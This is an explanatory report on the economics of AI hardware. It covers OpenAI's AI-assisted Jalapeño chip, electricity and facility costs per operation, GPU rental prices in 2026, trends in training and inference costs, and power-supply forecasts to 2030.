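AI deserves only part of the credit, because Broadcom has long experience turning designs into working silicon and OpenAI had plenty of money. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI says AI assistance made the chip's matrix circuits 10 percent smaller and its vector circuits 8 percent smaller. These savings are useful but small compared with the gains that start-ups advertise. The main benefit was probably saved time, because the software could try many layouts while engineers worked on other problems.

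The steps after tape-out have not become faster. Axios reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most production at the end of 2027, two years after tape-out. Google put its first TPU into service 15 months after starting, without help from AI. The comparison favors the TPU, which was a much simpler chip on an older process, with no stacked memory. Still, better design tools can't shorten the wait for factory capacity or the months a wafer spends in production.

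Jalapeño has a modest measured lead in efficiency over Nvidia's chips. On three open models, OpenAI found that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, with each system running at its highest throughput. The comparison uses the chips' rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for Nvidia's. Although less efficient, the GB300 still produced 20 to 30 percent more per package on the two models where it was tested. OpenAI also lists a 104-fold advantage in throughput per kilowatt on one model, but this applies only at the GB300's highest speed per user, where the GPU is extremely inefficient.

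If rivals improve by 40 percent a year, a lead of 1.5- to 1.9-fold disappears in 14 to 23 months. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, is already arriving. Shan and colleagues consider it the fairer baseline because it uses the same new type of memory as Jalapeño, and they put its performance per megawatt at 5.4 times that of the GB200. They found that Jalapeño still beat Rubin's July results per megawatt and roughly matched them per dollar. Rubin's results included speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead for the large one to check, while Jalapeño's did not. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis checked the runs in its laboratory. But the test used single requests with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, which are much easier to serve than the long, repeated exchanges of AI agents. A revised version of Jalapeño, already in production in August, should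 be about 25 percent more efficient.

AI agents did more of the work on Frostbite, a general-purpose processor whose entirely new architecture they designed, according to a start-up. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that executes instructions strictly in sequence. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the lead was 3.83-fold. These results come from tests of the design, not from a manufactured chip. They are also a poor guide to how AI-designed hardware would compare with a GPU, because the baseline is a CPU core. If Frostbite took three years to reach customers and ordinary processors improved by 30 percent a year, roughly the pace of Koomey's law since 2000, the 3.83-fold lead would shrink to about 1.7-fold.

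## What chip efficiency does to the cost of training and running AI

Electricity makes up only about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a large AI data centre, so even a chip that used 100 times less energy would, on typical figures, cut the combined cost of the chip and its electricity by only 9 percent. The saving grows to 23 percent if the building also needs less power and cooling equipment. Energy efficiency is worth far more where a site can't get more power, because operations per joule then determine how much computing the site can do. Grid delays have made this a common problem. Prices for AI of a given ability have recently fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3, but total spending has kept rising.

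### The cost of one operation

The owner of a chip pays for the hardware, the facility around it and the electricity:

cost per operation = (hardware + facility + electricity) / operations delivered.

The operations delivered equal peak speed × utilisation × time in service.

A $40,000 chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, as the B300 does, uses about 49,000 kilowatt-hours over four years of running. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $3,900. If the chip used one-hundredth of the energy, the electricity would cost $39, and the total for chip and electricity would fall 9 percent, from $43,900 to $40,000.

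The facility contains transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment, all sized for the power they must handle. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* puts the 2026 cost at about $11.3 million per megawatt of computing equipment, or $15,800 for this chip. A building outlasts several generations of chips, so only part of that cost belongs to this chip. In a cost model of a large data centre, Epoch AI sets the yearly cost at 13 percent of the construction cost, which covers wear and the return investors expect. Over four years, that comes to about $8,200.

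| Cost over four years | Today | 10 times less energy | 100 times less energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Electricity | $3,900 | $390 | $39 |
| Facility | $8,200 | $820 | $82 |
| Total | $52,100 | $41,200 | $40,100 |
| Saving | – | 21% | 23% |

Nearly all of the saving from lower energy use comes from the first tenfold reduction. Halving the price of the chip would save 38 percent, more than any reduction in its energy use could.

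At 40 percent utilisation and the B300's 16-bit speed, the chip performs about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in four years, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. The table assumes that a more efficient chip would perform the same number of operations. But heat limits the speed of many chips, so a designer could instead use the saved energy to run more circuits at once. If a chip of the same price and power did 10 times as much work, operations per dollar would also rise 10-fold. The value of an energy saving therefore depends on whether the designer can turn it into speed without adding much silicon. Etched says that its low-voltage chip does this, but reversible logic runs too slowly.

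### Electricity's share at a whole site

Epoch AI's model describes a site with 1 gigawatt of Nvidia GB200 servers, which costs $8.5 billion a year. For each watt that reaches the computers, the site draws another 0.14 watts for cooling and other overhead. It runs at 71 percent of full load on average and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, so its yearly electricity bill is

1,000,000 kilowatts × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion.

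That is 7 percent of the total. At Groww's construction cost, the facility would add about $1.5 billion, or 17 percent. Most of the rest pays for servers and networking.

Other estimates of the electricity bill are about twice as high. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects electricity for a 1-gigawatt Vera Rubin site to cost $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation to cost about six times as much. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites the same electricity bill from the investment firm Bernstein, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a site would have to run at full power all year to reach $1.3 billion. On Foxconn's figures, electricity is 14 percent of the combined cost of power and depreciation, so hardware remains the main expense even under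 these less favourable assumptions.

The lifetime of the hardware affects annual cost more than the price of electricity does. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The difference is 10 times the whole electricity bill. Rapid progress in chips gives owners more reason to replace old equipment sooner.

### Sites with a fixed power supply

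If a site can't get more electricity, its output is

operations per second = power available to the chips × operations per joule.

If such a site replaced its H100s with B300s, its power supply could run half as many chips, and its peak 16-bit output would rise by 26 percent, the same as the gain in operations per joule. A chip with twice the operations per joule would double the output, which would otherwise take a second site. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but a grid connection can take longer.

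Rental prices suggest how much a kilowatt-hour is worth when power is scarce. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 per hour in late November. At 1.4 kilowatts, that is $7.75 of rent per kilowatt-hour, about 90 times the cost of the electricity. Saving a kilowatt-hour would save the owner of a site with spare power a few cents, while an owner with no spare power could use it to run another chip.

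In its November outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double the present amount, and warns of strain on grids and equipment supply chains (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The projection assumes governments' stated policies (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 large AI sites in the outlook, with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and identifies power grids, not chips, as the bottleneck.

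Equipment for new power supplies takes years to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in*, from currentclimatedp, lists the IEA's lead times as two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. Some developers plan to generate electricity on site instead of waiting for the grid, but only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts they have proposed are under construction. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to supply data centres rose 70 percent in 2025, which lengthens the queue.

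Chips are scarce as well. High-end memory has a lead time of one to two years, and IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory, among the bottlenecks. Getting more operations per joule does not relieve these shortages, so the most useful kind of efficiency depends on what an operator is short of.

| Scarce input | What limits output | Improvement that helps |
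|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Operations per joule | Lower energy per operation |
| Wafers and packaging | Operations per second from each chip | Faster chips, even if they draw more power |
| High-bandwidth memory | Output per gigabyte | Lower precision, smaller models |
| Money | Operations per dollar | Cheaper or longer-lasting chips |

Reversible logic, for example, would help a site that is short of power but make a packaging shortage worse.

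### Rental prices in 2026

Renting a chip became more expensive in 2026, even though new chips offered more operations per dollar to companies that bought them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced an index of one-year rental contracts for the H100, a chip released in 2022. According to a summary by 2ooks (2026), the price rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and providers had sold out of chips available without a contract. By mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a price of $2.74 in transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53. These indexes measure different kinds of rental, so the rise from $1.70 to $2.74 is only a rough estimate of how much prices increased.

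Rental prices rose more for newer chips. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median advertised price of the newest group, which includes the B200 and B300, rose from $2.12 per hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that increase occurred because more powerful chips joined the group. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

At these prices, the latest chip isn't always the best value. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour performs 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, compared with 0.8 × 10¹⁸ for a B300 at $10.85. The B300 is the better value only if the customer can use 4-bit precision, at which it performs 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, compared with 2.6 × 10¹⁸ for the H100 at 8 bits.

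Rental prices seem to reflect scarcity, since owning the equipment costs much less. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt per year is about $1.36 per hour for 1.4 kilowatts. Doubling that to cover the processors and network equipment that share the power still gives only a quarter of the B300's rental price. While the shortage lasts, most of the benefit of a more efficient chip therefore goes to its owner or seller, and customers may gain little.

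*Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia has told large customers to expect price increases of more than 15 percent on servers shipping in early 2027, because memory has become more expensive. If the chips' performance per dollar would otherwise have risen 49 percent in a year, a 15 percent price increase would reduce that gain to about 30 percent (1.49 / 1.15 ≈ 1.30).

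### The cost of training

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. The cost of one operation has therefore changed each year by a factor of

3.5 / 5 = 0.70,

a fall of 30 percent. A dollar buys 1 / 0.70 ≈ 1.43 times as many training operations as it did a year earlier. That is close to the 49 percent yearly gain in chip price-performance, although the two estimates cover different years.

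Most of the growth in training computation has come from larger budgets. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper operations account for ln 1.43 / ln 5 ≈ 22 percent of the growth and higher spending for the other 78 percent. If budgets stopped growing, training computation would rise only 43 percent a year and would take four and a half years to grow fivefold, as it now does in one. A slowdown in chips would have a much smaller effect. If operations per dollar rose only 20 percent a year while budgets kept growing 3.5-fold, computation would still grow 3.5 × 1.2 = 4.2-fold a year.

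The cost of training a model to a given ability falls faster than the cost of each operation, because developers also find ways to use fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that better training techniques and data cut the operations needed about 3-fold a year. Operations also get 1.43-fold cheaper each year, so the cost of reaching a given ability falls 3 × 1.43 ≈ 4.3-fold a year. Developers' bills have still gone up because they have used these savings to train better models.

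### The price of using a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly AI of a given ability gets cheaper to use. They collected the prices that providers charged per token between April 2024 and late 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. This matters because a reasoning model may charge little per token but write very long answers. They then fitted the equation

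log(price of running the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × time.

The term for performance accounts for differences in score, so *c* shows how the price changes over time at a constant score. If time is in years and *c* is −1.6, for example, the price falls by a factor of *e*^1.6 ≈ 5 each year. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a customer who cares about cost would choose among these.

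For these models, the price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It fell about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues included all models. Their evidence for software engineering is weak, because they had only 21 prices for the software engineering benchmark and the results are compatible with no decline.

The estimate of algorithms' contribution comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can offer such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Dividing out the fall in hardware prices leaves an improvement of about 3-fold a year. If hardware added Epoch AI's 1.49-fold, the two together explain a factor of 4.5. Lower profit margins and other causes would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.1 to 2.2.

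How fast the price of AI falls depends heavily on the level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Hardware alone could account for most of the slower decline. The fastest declines probably don't last for any one ability, because new abilities start out expensive and developers quickly find cheaper ways to provide them.

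Higher rental prices in 2026 would have slowed the decline in costs for companies that rent their chips. If a provider paid 1.6 times as much per hour for an H100 as a year earlier, and algorithms still improved 3-fold, its cost for a given ability would have fallen about 1.9-fold (3 / 1.6).

Electricity makes up little of any of these prices. Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million such answers costs about $50.

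### Price-performance over five years

Because yearly gains compound, price-performance rises 2.5-fold in five years at 20 percent a year, compared with 5.4-fold at 40 percent and 7.3-fold at 49 percent.

An unusually good new chip would raise the average further. Suppose a chip offers 10 times the operations per dollar of its competitors and takes 20 percent of spending. The average dollar then buys

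0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8

times as many operations. The last column of the table applies this factor to each trend.

| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | After five years | With the new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | An assumed slowdown | 2.5× | 7.0× |
| 40% | Close to Nvidia's GPUs since 2007 (41%) | 5.4× | 15× |
| 49% | Epoch AI's estimate for 2023–2025 | 7.3× | 21× |

A breakthrough of this size would roughly offset a slowdown from 49 to 20 percent a year. Judging by earlier alternatives, such a chip is unlikely to arrive within five years with its full advantage intact. Its maker would also have little reason to price it so low while chips are in short supply.

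Google's TPU v6e had the best performance per dollar in Epoch AI's comparison, yet it accounted for $1.6 billion of about $60 billion in spending in the last quarter of 2025, or less than 3 percent. Nvidia's GB300 accounted for more than half. Sales can grow quickly once a company has secured production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and that their combined computing power doubled.

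A rate between 20 and 40 percent seems more likely than 49 percent for the next five years. The move to 4-bit numbers raised the recent rate, but chipmakers can shorten the numbers this way at most twice more, and memory is getting more expensive.

### Forecasts of money and of power

Computing could grow faster under spending forecasts than under electricity forecasts. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that data centre spending will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028, or 45 percent a year. If price-performance grows 49 percent a year, the computing power companies buy would grow about 2.2-fold a year (1.45 × 1.49). Epoch AI finds that it has recently grown 2.5-fold a year.

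IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that electricity use by all data centres would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, slightly less than in the November outlook. Enlit World reports that the agency expects AI-focused sites to triple their use to 465 terawatt-hours. Tripling in five years is growth of 25 percent a year. With operations per joule rising 40 percent a year, those sites could perform 1.25 × 1.4 ≈ 1.7 times as many operations each year as the year before.

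| Forecast or trend | Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, November 2026 | Electricity for all data centres | 16% |
| IEA, earlier in 2026 | Electricity for AI-focused data centres | 25% |
| Bank of America | Data centre spending | 45% |
| Epoch AI | Computing power of chips sold | 2.5× |
| Epoch AI | Computation used to train leading models | 5× |

These figures can't all hold until 2030 unless chips improve much faster than they have. For computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year while electricity use grows 25 percent a year, operations per joule would have to double every year. Between the H100 and the B300, operations per joule rose only about 50 percent a year, even with the one-time gain from 4-bit numbers. The useful output of AI could still grow faster than the number of operations, because better software and networks reduce the time chips sit idle.

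Epoch AI says that the trends in training "appear set to continue through 2030". The 5-fold annual growth in computation is doubtful, however, because of the power it would require. If operations per joule improve 40 percent a year, a training run of the same length needs 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6 times as much power as the year before. If a run drew 100 megawatts in 2026, its 2030 counterpart would draw 16 gigawatts, about a third of the planned capacity of the 93 large sites in the IEA's outlook. Longer runs and lower precision would reduce that figure, but they would have to reduce it a great deal for the growth to continue.

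Construction plans also suggest that growth will slow somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that pace, the record would double about every 11 months, although another company could break it sooner.

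The IEA could instead be underestimating how fast computing will grow, since it assumes that equipment shortages will hold back data centres for several years. If companies found a quicker way to supply power, operations per dollar would again matter more than operations per joule.

### Whether cheaper computing lowers spending

Total spending equals the price of an operation multiplied by the number of operations. If the price halves, spending falls only if customers buy fewer than twice as many operations. Economists call the extra use that efficiency causes a rebound, and it can be large enough to cancel the saving.

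AI chips have become cheaper per operation while spending on them has risen. The table shows sums of Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in constant 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Change in performance per dollar | Growth in performance bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | +23% | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | +91% | 3.1× |

In 2025 a dollar bought nearly twice as much performance as in 2024, so buyers could have had the same performance for about half the money, but they spent 63 percent more. Lower prices may not have caused the increase. Spending tripled in 2024, when performance per dollar improved much less, so most of the demand probably came from better models and companies' expectations of future profit.

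Users of AI models have behaved similarly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed the same or rose, even though the price of achieving any given score fell several-fold a year. Developers released larger models that reason for longer, and testing some of them on software problems cost thousands of dollars. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* likewise projects that data centres' electricity use will double by 2030 because more people are using AI and energy-intensive uses such as AI agents are spreading.

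The owner of a site with a fixed power supply has more work than the site can handle, so all the electricity saved by more efficient chips goes to doing more work. Efficient chips reduce electricity use only where customers already have as much computing as they want, and rental prices suggest that they don't today.

Financing may limit spending before demand does. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding. If their budgets levelled off, the computing power they buy each year would grow only as fast as operations per dollar, by 20 to 49 percent a year in the scenarios above instead of 150 percent.
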